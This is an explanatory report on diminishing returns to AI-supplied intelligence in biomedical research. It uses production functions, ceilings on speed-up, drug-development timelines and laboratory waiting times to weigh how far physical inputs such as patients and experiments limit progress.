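# Complementary inputs and diminishing returns to intelligence in biomedical research

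## What the argument says and the ideas it rests on

Biomedical research is the study of how living bodies function and fail, and the use of that knowledge to develop treatments. Scientists read, form hypotheses, design studies, analyse results and decide what to try next. This report calls all of this information-processing cognition. The rest of the work is physical. Cells have to grow in dishes, animals have to live long enough to show an effect, patients have to take a drug and come back for examination, and a factory has to make every batch to the same standard. Artificial intelligence (AI) can in principle supply enormous amounts of cognition, but it cannot supply the patients that studies need.

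The argument follows from this contrast. If new treatments need both thinking and physical work, and thinking is a poor substitute for the physical work, then adding intelligence speeds up medical progress only to a certain point. The argument is consistent with a limit of one and a half times today's pace or fifty times, so people who accept it can still disagree about nearly all the important practical questions.

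### A laboratory with a hundred slots

Suppose a laboratory has the equipment and staff to run 100 experiments a year. With its present scientists, 20 experiments produce results the laboratory can build on, and the other 80 are wasted on badly chosen ideas. The laboratory then hires better scientists, who avoid half of that waste, and the number of useful experiments rises to 60. Even better scientists halve the remaining waste and raise the number to 80. Two more improvements of the same kind raise it to 90 and then 95. The successive gains are 40, 20, 10 and 5. Scientists who never chose badly would reach 100, the most experiments the laboratory can run.

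An input is anything that research uses up or occupies, such as cognition, experiment slots, patients, calendar time, or factory capacity. Economists call inputs complementary when each makes the other more useful and neither replaces the other well. Cognition and slots are complementary in this example because with 200 slots, the first round of hiring would have added 80 useful experiments instead of 40. Inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other. For example, a chemist who can calculate whether a compound will dissolve in water doesn't need to measure it, so cognition frees a slot.

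The marginal return to intelligence is the extra progress from a little more cognition while the other inputs stay fixed. In the laboratory example, it falls with every round of hiring. A bottleneck is the input or step that limits output, so improving anything else helps little. In this example, the bottleneck shifts from the scientists' talent to the number of experiment slots. At first, better scientists would add 40 useful experiments, while doubling the slots would add only 20. Once 95 of every 100 experiments are useful, better scientists can add at most 5, while doubling the slots would add 95.

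The ceiling is the largest multiple by which progress can speed up when cognition becomes unlimited and the other stated conditions hold. Here it is five, because 100 is five times 20. A laboratory that began with 5 useful experiments would have a ceiling of 20, and one that began with 80 would have a ceiling of 1.25. We therefore can't infer much about the size of the gain from diminishing returns alone; we also need to know how much of the scarce input researchers now waste. An optimist will want to dispute the example's assumption that a slot yields one answer whoever uses it, since a scientist who found a way to test ten ideas in a single slot would exceed the ceiling.

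In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones takes two equally important inputs, each starting at 1, and lets output be their harmonic mean, a kind of average in which the smaller value dominates. If one input grows without limit while the other stays at 1, output rises from 1 towards 2 but never reaches it. He thinks researchers have already experienced jumps like this in one input. His computer inverts in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate. The comparison is limited because matrix inversion is one narrow task, whereas a very capable AI would take over many tasks together. Jones accepts this, and concludes that the share of research tasks AI can perform matters more than how well it performs any one of them.

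### Amodei's essay and its five limits

Much of the present debate's vocabulary comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who earlier worked in biology. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what AI might achieve if its development goes well. He assumes "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct people, robots and laboratory equipment. Millions of copies work separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

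Amodei imagines AI as a virtual biologist that not only analyses data but also chooses experiments, tells others to run them and invents new methods. The common objection that AI can analyse data but cannot produce any therefore does not apply to his position. However, the experiments the virtual biologist orders would not necessarily finish any sooner.

Amodei rejects two extreme views of what such a system would do. The first is that superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world in seconds or days. He objects that somebody still has to build hardware and run biological experiments. The second is that data and social factors already limit the pace of progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He finds this equally implausible, because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very able people would make drastically faster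 progress. He still treats the second view with respect and credits the writers Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias with raising it, though he doubts that either fully believes it.

Amodei borrows an idea from economics to find a position between the extremes. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, more pilots help little. He proposes asking, in the same way, what a task needs besides intelligence and which of those things runs short when intelligence is plentiful. He suggests five possible limiting factors.

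- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals live at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last. Time that biology sets in this way, and that faster work does not shorten, is non-compressible time.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. In biology Amodei sees a shortage of quality more than of quantity. The protein measurements he once collected did not reveal which cells the proteins came from.
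- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so a vast increase in computing power buys only a slightly longer forecast.
- Constraints from humans. These include the legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light or the minimum energy that it takes to erase a bit of information.

For biology he singles out speed, data and complexity, and adds human constraints once clinical trials begin. The first three are connected, because a complex body yields ambiguous data, better data require more experiments, and experiments take time.

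Amodei also argues that in the short run, the other inputs heavily limit what intelligence can achieve. Over time, greater intelligence makes it possible to work around some of them, for instance through a method that lets researchers learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or through better-run trials. He expects this to happen quickly enough to speed up biology roughly tenfold, a forecast that depends on how far researchers can redesign their methods.

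Critics disagree about whether Amodei's estimate is too optimistic or too cautious. Cowen, an economist, replied in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* that human imperfections and existing institutions and laws will slow progress more than Amodei allows. His reply is two sentences long and gives no numbers. Several commenters in *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, a discussion on a mirror site of the forum LessWrong, thought Amodei was too cautious. They argued that AI would not stop at the level of the best humans and might build molecule-scale machines that would remove the limit on experiments. Their case relies on these machines, which one of them grants may not be physically possible. Cowen and the commenters are all arguing about how much inputs other than intelligence limit progress, and for how long, and evidence can help answer that question.

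### From a biological idea to a medicine

Drug development usually begins with a target, a molecule that plays a part in a disease and that a medicine might act on. Researchers use laboratory tests, genetic studies and computation to look for a target. They then search for a compound that acts on the target, improve it, and test it in cells and animals for signs of benefit and harm.

Before testing the compound in people in the United States, its developer must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines may be sold. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the application contains animal and toxicity data, plans for the trials and information on manufacturing, and the agency has 30 days to review it. Phase I then tests doses and side effects in 20 to 100 people. In Phase II, up to several hundred patients receive the drug,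 which is enough to refine the research questions but too few to show whether the drug works. Phase III enrols 300 to 3,000 patients to test whether the drug benefits them, and supplies most of the safety data. A developer normally needs two large controlled trials before applying for approval.

Work on manufacturing starts long before the end of drug development, where most diagrams place it. The FDA asks for manufacturing information before Phase I, and the Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* counts the design of production processes as part of development.

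Published figures for the length of each stage differ, and these ranges combine three sources. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives an average of about 14 years from the start of discovery to launch, not counting the basic research that came before. The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process* gives longer times for the laboratory stages, and *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives longer trial phases, based on data from 2011 to 2020.

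| Stage | Usual length | Main inputs besides cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Target and discovery | 4.5 to 6 years | Laboratory experiments, cell cultures, compounds |
| Animal and safety testing | 1 to 3 years | Animals, test batches, waiting for harm to appear |
| Phase I | 1.5 to 2.3 years | Volunteers, clinics |
| Phase II | 2.5 to 3.6 years | Patients, follow-up time |
| Phase III | 2.5 to 3.3 years | Many more patients, trial sites, follow-up time |
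| Review and launch | 0.5 to 1.5 years | Regulators' time, completed trial data |
| Manufacture | Alongside the trials, then for as long as the drug is on sale | Factory capacity, materials, quality tests |

Every row of the table includes cognition as an input, but the other inputs change. Rows near the top also require experiments and animals, those in the middle require patients and calendar time, and those at the bottom require factories. The Congressional Budget Office's *How Changes to Funding for the NIH* (2025) reports that businesses spent $116 billion on pharmaceutical research and development in 2022, about two-thirds of it on clinical trials and other late-stage work.

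The Congressional Budget Office uses an average of about seven years for the period from Phase I to approval, while the averages in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* add up to 10.5 years. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) examined 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022 and timed them from the application to begin human testing. The median was 8.3 years for drugs that used none of the agency's programmes for speeding development and 7.0 years for drugs that used at least one. These sources count different drugs and measure from different starting points, so a summary can't be much more precise than "seven to ten years".

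Each of these figures includes more time than biology requires. The FDA describes a single Phase I study as lasting several months, while the phase as a whole takes around two years. A phase can include more than one study, and developers also spend time planning, recruiting, analysing and deciding. Some of that work is cognitive, and AI might shorten it without changing how fast any patient's disease progresses. The variation between drugs also suggests that typical development times could be shorter. In *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, a study of medicines for rare diseases, the median drug spent 7.2 years in clinical development, but adagrasib spent only 2.9. According to *Current landscape of innovative drug development and regulatory support in China*, the drugs approved there in 2022 took an average of 7.6 years from first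 trial approval to market, and nearly half took less than five.

A single ceiling for all of medicine would also hide considerable differences between diseases. Phase II takes 5.0 years for urology drugs and 3.8 years for cardiovascular drugs, according to figures in the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*.

Because the stages follow one another, a change in the early stages takes a long time to reach patients. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the effects of a permanent 10 percent cut in funding for outside preclinical research from the National Institutes of Health, the main US public funder of medical research. The number of drug candidates ready for Phase I would fall by 4.5 percent, but the full decline would take 12 years, and the full effect on the number of new drugs on the market would come only in the third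 decade. The estimate is for a funding cut, and AI might shorten the early delay, but extra candidates would still have to go through the trials.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that intelligence has diminishing returns may mean that other inputs are scarce, that ideas get harder to find, or that intelligence itself stops being useful beyond some level. The example of the laboratory with 100 slots helps distinguish these claims.

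In the case already described, slots are scarce. The scientists have more good ideas than they can test, and more slots would speed them up again. The argument about biomedical research rests mainly on this claim of scarcity.

Ideas can become harder to find over time. Suppose the laboratory keeps the same scientists and the same slots for twenty years. It answers the easy questions early, and useful experiments drop from 20 a year to 15 and then to 10. This could happen even if the laboratory had no bottleneck and expanded every input in step, so Jones treats it separately from bottlenecks. On his reading of the evidence from economic growth and computer chips, proportional progress slows as a field advances unless research effort grows. If so, a sudden improvement in AI would raise the growth rate more at first than later. Bottlenecks can limit the immediate speed-up and harder-to-find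 ideas can make it fade, but treating these as a single effect would misestimate both.

The claim that intelligence has an upper limit of usefulness is that a scientist who already learns everything each result can show cannot do better by being cleverer. Weather is the usual example. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* points out that forecasters have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and that small errors in the starting data grow. This example also involves a complementary input, since observations are scarce and more of them would help somewhat. Others have argued from computer science that AI will turn out weak because many problems require steeply more computing as they get larger. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, answers that this ignores the option of adding resources and the possibility that a small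 advantage in intelligence brings a disproportionate reward.

Gwern may well be right, but the scarcity argument would still hold. A laboratory that can run only 100 experiments, each of which can answer only one question, can answer at most 100 questions, no matter how intelligent its scientists are.

### A limit on speed is not a verdict of uselessness

To argue that AI will do little for medicine, a sceptic has to show that the limit on the pace of research is close to today's pace, not just that a limit exists. That requires evidence about how well researchers already use their experiments, patients and time. Amodei believes in the limits and still expects very large gains, and these two views are consistent.

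Even tightly limited gains from AI can matter a great deal. Jones considers a case in which AI raises annual productivity growth across the whole economy from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, far short of the tenfold acceleration he would call transformative. After 150 years, living standards would be about 50 times today's. In medicine, the Congressional Budget Office expects the FDA to approve about 44 new drugs a year under current law. If AI could raise that rate by only half, the FDA would approve 22 more drugs a year once the extra candidates had come through their trials.

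## How a production function puts a ceiling on the gain from intelligence

The laboratory with 100 slots had a ceiling because each slot yielded one answer no matter who used it. In most research, one input can partly replace another. A team with better analysts can learn more from the same mice, and a team with plenty of mice can plan less carefully. Economists describe this trade-off with a production function, an equation that gives the quantity of output for any quantities of inputs. Whether there is a ceiling depends on how easily the inputs replace one another. Its height depends on this too, and on how much of today's spending goes to the work that AI improves.

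### The equation and its special cases

The usual choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES. With two inputs it is

Y = [a·C^θ + (1 − a)·E^θ]^(1/θ)

Y is progress per year, C is cognition, and E is everything else the research needs, such as experiments and patients. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much cognition matters relative to the rest. The equation raises each input to the power θ, takes a weighted average, and raises that average to the power 1/θ. The result is an average of the two inputs, and θ determines which kind of average.

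The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ), describes how a laboratory changes its mix of inputs when their relative prices change. If σ is 0.5 and cognition becomes 100 times cheaper relative to experiments, the laboratory will use 10 times as much cognition per experiment, since 100^0.5 is 10. But each unit of cognition costs a hundredth as much relative to experiments, so the ratio of spending on cognition to spending on experiments falls to a tenth of its old level. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes very cheap ends up taking a small part of the budget.

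The table starts with both inputs at 1 and equal weights, so output is also 1. Cognition then grows while the other input stays at 1.

| Special case | θ | σ | Output when C = 10 | Output when C = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (ordinary average) | 1 | Infinite | 5.5 | 50.5 | None |
| Cobb-Douglas (geometric mean) | 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
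| Fixed proportions (the smaller input) | −∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If cognition and experiments are perfect substitutes, cognition could do the whole job alone, but if they must be used in fixed proportions, extra cognition adds nothing. People tend to overlook the Cobb-Douglas case, where the elasticity of substitution (σ) equals 1. Output is then zero without experiments, yet it grows without limit as cognition grows. Someone can therefore agree that nobody will ever develop a drug without patients and still deny that there is a ceiling, since a ceiling requires σ to be below 1.

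When θ is negative, a large number raised to the power θ is close to zero. With θ = −1, for example, 100 becomes 0.01. As cognition grows, its term in the equation therefore shrinks toward zero, leaving the term for the scarce input to determine output.

### Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones applies this equation to research divided into many small tasks. People can do all of the tasks, and machines can do some. He counts AI, microscopes, centrifuges and other equipment as machines. The pace of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and θ, which he assumes is negative.

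In the model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and cannot influence prices. It gives a task to a machine only if the machine delivers more per dollar than a person, and it divides its budget to get as much progress as possible. If machines take a share s of spending, a 1 percent improvement in machines speeds up progress by s percent. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in American and international statistics, so Jones usually sets s at one-third. Each further improvement helps less, because a laboratory with better machines needs to spend less of its budget on them.

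To find the effect of unlimited improvement, we can use the version with two inputs. Let p be the price of cognition, q the price of everything else, and K the lowest possible cost of one unit of progress. For a laboratory that spends its money well,

K^(1 − σ) = a^σ·p^(1 − σ) + (1 − a)^σ·q^(1 − σ)

Each term on the right, as a fraction of the total, equals the share of the budget that goes on that input. The share for cognition is s. Now let AI push the price of useful cognition towards zero. If σ is below 1, the cognition term vanishes and the total falls to (1 − s) times its old value. The cost K therefore falls to (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ)) times its old value, and the same budget buys correspondingly more progress:

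Ceiling with a fixed budget = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Jones's main examples use θ = −1, which means σ = 0.5 and an exponent of −2. The ceiling is then 1 divided by the square of the share of spending that AI does not improve.

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely good | Share of today's spending left unimproved | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| Everything machines do now | 2/3 | 2.25 |
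| Everything machines do now, and 25% of human research tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| Everything machines do now, and 90% of human research tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

These figures explain why Jones considers the range of tasks AI can do more important than brilliance at a few of them. For a tenfold gain, AI has to take over at least about half of human research tasks, however good it is at them. If its share is 60 percent, machines have to become about 100 times more productive, and if its share is 80 percent, about 10 times is enough. Machines also have to improve, because if they do half of all tasks today and take over the rest without getting any better, progress speeds up only 2.25 times.

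Jones separates people from machines, whereas the argument about medicine separates cognition from physical work, so none of these figures is a forecast for medicine. In the row with a ceiling of 2.25, the unimproved tasks are those of human researchers, including the thinking that a very capable AI would take over. In the row with a ceiling of 225, centrifuges and microscopes become infinitely productive along with AI. If AI took over 90 percent of human tasks but left half of the machine tasks unimproved, the total unimproved share would be 7/30 instead of 1/15, and the same formula would give a ceiling of 18 instead of 225.

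Jones adds that bottlenecks can be nested. A person depends on many organs, and the failure of any one can be fatal, so much faster progress against cancer would extend lives only moderately if progress against heart disease and dementia stayed slow. A ceiling for research on one disease may therefore overstate how quickly overall health can improve.

### Constant prices or fixed quantities

Suppose a research programme spends $10 million a year, half on cognition and half on experiments and patients, so that s = 0.5. Suppose also that σ = 0.5. If one unit of each input is the amount the programme buys today, then its output today is 1.

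If cognition becomes unlimited while experiments stay at one unit, output rises to 2. The programme also no longer needs to spend $5 million on thinking. If it can spend that money on a second unit of experiments at the old price, output doubles again, to 4. The fixed-budget formula gives the same answer, since 0.5^(−2) = 4.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the ceiling for the case in which the quantity of the other input cannot change. (This is the growth economist Charles Jones, writing with Christopher Tonetti.) They start from the production function itself. If each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, cognition's share of spending, s, equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. Unlimited cognition removes that part and leaves (1 − s) of the sum. Reversing the power θ gives

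Ceiling with fixed quantities = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

For the programme, this is 2. The fixed-budget ceiling is 1/(1 − s) times the fixed-quantity ceiling, whatever the value of σ. Spending on scarce inputs can rise by that factor once thinking costs nothing.

Which ceiling applies depends on the buyer and the input. A single laboratory that wants twice as many mice or twice as much DNA sequencing can usually order them at about today's price. Jones argues that prices can be treated as constant because research is only about 3 percent of the economy and barely affects overall wages or the cost of capital. This is reasonable for steel, electricity and office space, but much less so for people with a particular disease. If a country has 300 patients with a rare disorder and all of them are already in trials, researchers cannot use money saved on analysis to recruit more there.

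Many inputs lie between these extremes. If every company tries to expand its trials at once, they will bid up the price of experienced trial sites and staff. If doubling the money buys only 40 percent more trial capacity, the programme's ceiling is 2.8. Over several years, hospitals can open new sites and train more nurses, so the ceiling can rise from near 2 towards 4.

Both formulas hold the total budget constant. In Jones's model, progress at constant prices rises in proportion to spending, so a programme that becomes four times as productive and also attracts twice the funding progresses eight times as fast. An optimist can reasonably expect funding to rise, because funders have more reason to pay for research that works. However, more money can't remove the limit set by a fixed number of patients.

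### What economists know about σ

The value σ = 0.5 comes mainly from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. Jones reports that they examined how differences among researchers affected research results, and estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimate was negative in every field and about −1 in the median field.

This is good evidence that a brilliant colleague cannot fully make up for a weak one. It is much less direct evidence about AI, because the study varied team members, not machines. Jones thinks the same principles apply, but a scientist brings both thinking and manual work to a team, so the estimate does not isolate cognition. Two scientists with overlapping skills may replace each other more easily than an analyst can replace a patient, in which case σ for medicine would be lower than 0.5. But an AI that invents new methods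 may make more experiments unnecessary than any colleague has, which would make σ higher. The estimate also comes from the ordinary range of human ability, while the ceiling requires σ to stay the same when cognition is thousands of times more plentiful.

Jones offers several other reasons to expect a low θ.

- In computing, Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a program's parts as a harmonic mean, which is exactly θ = −1. A program that spends half its time on a calculation can at most double its speed if the calculation becomes instantaneous. Calendar time limits a research project in a similar way when its steps have to follow one another.
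- In many projects, failure at one critical step ruins everything. This implies that θ is zero or lower. But at θ = 0 there is no ceiling, so this argument shows that every step is essential without showing that there is a limit.
- AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made an enormous difference to one task, and drug design as a whole did not speed up very much. Unfortunately, this tells us little about σ. If a task accounts for 2 percent of spending, even infinite skill at it gives a ceiling of 1.04 at σ = 0.5 with a fixed budget. Improving such a narrow task would have a small effect at higher values of σ too.

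The history of computers raises a similar problem. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's remark that a modern desk holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the American economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) attributes this to people still having to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This explains the past well but weakens the comparison with AI. A shortage of human thought may have limited the gains from computers, and a sufficiently capable AI would relieve it by choosing hypotheses itself.

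Another approach takes σ from studies of capital and labour across the economy. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature review that arrives at 0.3 and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They use 0.3, reasoning that firms can also respond to cheap machines by moving tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. They also note that computers' share of income in American private business rose to about 4.3 percent around 2000 and then fell to 3.0 percent, while computing power grew enormously. A σ below 1 predicts a falling share. However, these income figures cover shops and banks as well as laboratories.

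The model in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) requires the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical work, which is much closer to the one that matters for medicine. Kording and Marinescu say that no one has measured it directly, so they borrow 0.6 from studies of capital and labour in manufacturing, assuming that capital resembles physical work and labour resembles intelligence. The match is poor in a laboratory, where a technician feeding mice is labour and a computer analysing their genes is capital.

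Small differences between these estimates imply large differences in the ceiling. In each cell below, the left number is for fixed quantities of the other inputs, and the right number is for a fixed budget and constant prices.

| Share of spending on work AI makes unlimited (s) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 / 1.5 | 1.3 / 1.8 | 2.0 / 2.6 |
| 50% | 1.3 / 2.7 | 2 / 4 | 5.0 / 10 |
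| 75% | 1.8 / 7.2 | 4 / 16 | 25 / 102 |
| 90% | 2.7 / 27 | 10 / 100 | 215 / 2,150 |

Current estimates of σ rule out very few of the ceilings in this table. If we assume that half of spending goes on cognition, we could defend any ceiling from 1.3 to 10. The share s is uncertain too. Most pharmaceutical research spending goes on late-stage work such as trials, but planning a trial and analysing its results are cognition, so we can't read s directly from spending by stage.

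Another problem with s is that a spending share measures the value of slightly more cognition today, and only if laboratories already divide their money well. Universities that spend grants under rules about salaries and equipment may not. The formulas then extrapolate from slightly more cognition to unlimited cognition by assuming that σ never changes. Jones proposes experiments that vary how well each research task is done and measure the effect on the result. In medicine, researchers could give AI systems of different ability the same problem with different numbers of laboratory tests, and see how far ability makes up for missing tests.

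### Intelligence saturation and weak links

Kording and Marinescu, an AI researcher and an economist, use the control of physical systems to argue that the gain from intelligence is limited. In robotics, an "effector" is anything that acts on the physical world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence makes the effector's movements more useful and less wasteful. Once no waste is left, the effector works at its physical limit and more intelligence adds nothing, which Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation.

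Kording and Marinescu's model has a physical sector and an intelligence sector, each with its own capital, and workers can move between them. Work counts as physical if someone or something has to be there to do it, so surgery is physical even though it takes a great deal of thought. When the two sectors are complementary, output approaches a finite limit however quickly AI grows. They also allow for the possibility that doubling the computing behind AI less than doubles the intelligence it supplies, which would delay the approach to the limit but not lower it.

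In the model, workers move into the physical sector as AI takes over intelligence tasks, which raises the physical sector's output. This is encouraging for medicine, because analysts at a research institute who retrained as technicians or trial coordinators would raise the limit in the same way, although they could not increase the number of patients.

Kording and Marinescu's evidence for saturation is weaker than the logic of their model. They note that two future Nobel Prize winners had IQ scores too low to qualify for a famous study of gifted children. This shows that IQ tests are poor at picking out great scientists, but it doesn't show that greater intelligence would fail to help science. They also cite falling productivity in medical research since at least the 1980s, despite more researchers and far more computing. Saturation could cause this, but so could ideas becoming harder to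 find. In the 2024 surveys they cite, AI saved American workers only 1.4 percent of their time, but those workers were using much less capable systems than today's.

Jones and Tonetti use the image of a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, and they apply the fixed-quantity formula to the whole economy. Software makes up about 2 percent of output, so if σ is 0.5, infinite productivity in everything software does would raise output by about 2 percent. If AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive labour, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3, by half with σ at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its starting level with σ at 0.75.

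In their model, if American business had stopped moving tasks from people to machines in 1950, it would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Like Benjamin Jones, they conclude that the number of tasks machines do matters most. The 87 percent figure deserves some caution, because they measured automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines performed in each decade, a method they call heroic. If automation was actually half as fast as they measured, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

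Their simulations of the future distinguish how high a ceiling is from how fast the economy approaches it. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend, whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3 percent of tasks forever. The two paths remain indistinguishable for about 75 years. If all machines instead improve as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people, so a few permanently scarce inputs make an enormous difference within decades.

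Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that little in the model is specific to AI. Its parameters are based on the past 40 years or more, and AI may change them, for example by helping scientists find and recombine earlier work. The model also assumes that machines and people can only replace each other within each task. In practice they often work together, so better machines could speed up the tasks that limit overall progress. Coey also expects strong incentives to direct innovation at the bottleneck. He acknowledges that he has not built the alternative model, so his objections show that the slow forecasts are uncertain but not how much faster progress would be.

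### A model in which the stages multiply

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, use a different equation, and no ceiling of this kind appears in it. They divide research into four stages and illustrate them with the search for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. The productivity of research is

ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here α is the probability that the team comes up with a question in a given period. The term β measures how well the team combines existing knowledge into an idea worth pursuing, such as a family of molecules that might work. The term γ is the probability that a test succeeds, which rises when AI proposes better molecules, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time.

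Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles productivity, however poor the others are. If AI makes each of the four stages three times as productive, the total rises 81-fold. In Benjamin Jones's model with a fixed budget, making every task three times as productive raises progress only threefold. People who think in terms of stages will therefore expect much larger gains than those who think in terms of scarce inputs.

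But most of the terms have a limit. Both α and γ are probabilities, so they cannot exceed 1. The contribution of β is also limited, because it stands in for the probability that the team finds a usable idea. Agrawal and colleagues approximate that probability as a multiple of β, which is accurate when the probability is small. Only δ, the number of tests per scientist, can keep rising. Suppose a team finds a question in half of all periods, a usable idea for one question in five, and a successful molecule in one test out of 50. Perfect cognition would multiply its output by 2 × 5 × 50, or 500. After that, the team would need more tests to go any faster.

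This example resembles the laboratory with 100 slots, but with several kinds of waste instead of one. The ceiling again does not depend on how the laboratory divides its spending. A laboratory could spend half its money on cognition and still waste 98 percent of its tests. The CES formula with σ = 0.5 and a fixed quantity of tests would put its ceiling at 2, while the count of wasted tests would put it at 50. Where researchers can count their failures, the count is the better guide because it requires no guess about σ, though they must know which failures better thinking could have prevented.

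The 500-fold gain is also in molecules that bind to a protein, not in medicines. The model treats the binding test as final, but a molecule that binds may still be toxic, or the protein may have little to do with the disease. Nothing in the equation represents patients. Agrawal and colleagues recognise this problem when they discuss medicine, where they expect clinical testing to remain a possible bottleneck. They cite a 2024 study by Cavalli, which found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold arrived, to check and interpret its predictions. Easier prediction made physical testing more valuable, as one would expect of complementary inputs.

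### Why mathematics is different

Benjamin Jones expects superintelligence to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, but perhaps only modestly in drug development. If 99 percent of spending in a field goes on work that AI can make unlimited, and σ is 0.5, the ceiling on the gain is 100-fold with fixed quantities of everything else and 10,000-fold with a fixed budget. The ceiling can be this high even when the inputs are just as complementary as they are in biology, because very little of the work remains as a bottleneck.

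In mathematics, even testing is cognitive, because testing a proof means checking its logic. Agrawal and colleagues mention Lean, a program that can check a proof mechanically. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

One famous result in mathematics shows that AI can reach the frontier of a field when neither the work nor the checking has to wait for anything physical. It does not measure how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving, and people still decide which theorems are worth having. Some biomedical research is also fairly free of physical delays. A group that reanalyses existing genetic databases spends most of its money on cognition, so its ceiling may be very high, at least until it needs new data. A group that runs vaccine trials spends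 a much smaller share on cognition, so unlimited cognition could multiply its output by much less.

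## Waiting time in the laboratory: the minimum length of a project and the number that can run at once

Leaving a flask of cells in an incubator overnight costs almost nothing, but the next experiment can't start until morning. Ceilings calculated from shares of spending leave out delays like this, so to find out how quickly a project could finish, we need to know how it divides its time.

### Amdahl's law as a rule about time

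Amdahl's law, which Benjamin Jones borrowed from computing to argue for a low σ, applies here. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued against machines that split a calculation among many processors. About 40 percent of the instructions in a typical program only organised data, and those apparently had to run one after another. He thought engineers might halve that share but doubted they could cut it by two thirds. So even if all the other instructions took no time, the program would run only five to seven times as fast.

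Amdahl's paper contains no equation, but his argument applies to any process in which some steps can speed up and others can't:

New time = compressible time ÷ speed-up + non-compressible time

As the speed-up grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays constant. The maximum speed-up for the whole project is therefore the original time divided by the non-compressible time. If a project spends a quarter of its time on waits that nothing can shorten, it can go at most four times as fast. This matches the fixed-quantity ceiling at σ = 0.5, but the calculation here doesn't require an estimate of σ, because the durations of consecutive steps add up.

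Sceptics like this rule because it sets a low ceiling on the overall speedup when AI can accelerate only a small share of the work. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project. Doing both 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5 percent. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy guesses that AI could address 30 percent of what slows down commercial aviation, which would limit the overall speedup to about 1.4 times. Both shares are illustrations, and Duraisamy acknowledges that they might change, since a capable enough AI might invent tools that shorten the physical steps as well.

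### How long cells and mice take

Much of the waiting in a laboratory is for cells to divide. According to Kan's *Breaking the Speed Limits of Biology*, the gut bacterium *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes under the best conditions, yeast in 90 minutes, and mammalian cells in 12 to 24 hours. Growing one cell into about a million takes 20 doublings, or about seven hours for *E. coli* and 10 to 20 days for mammalian cells at these rates.

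| What the laboratory waits for | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| One *E. coli* cell to become a million | 7 hours |
| One yeast cell to become a million | 30 hours |
| One mammalian cell to become a million | 10 to 20 days |
| Human tumour cells, implanted in a mouse, to form a tumour large enough for a drug test | 2 to 4 weeks |
| A new generation of mice, from mating to breeding age | 9 to 11 weeks |

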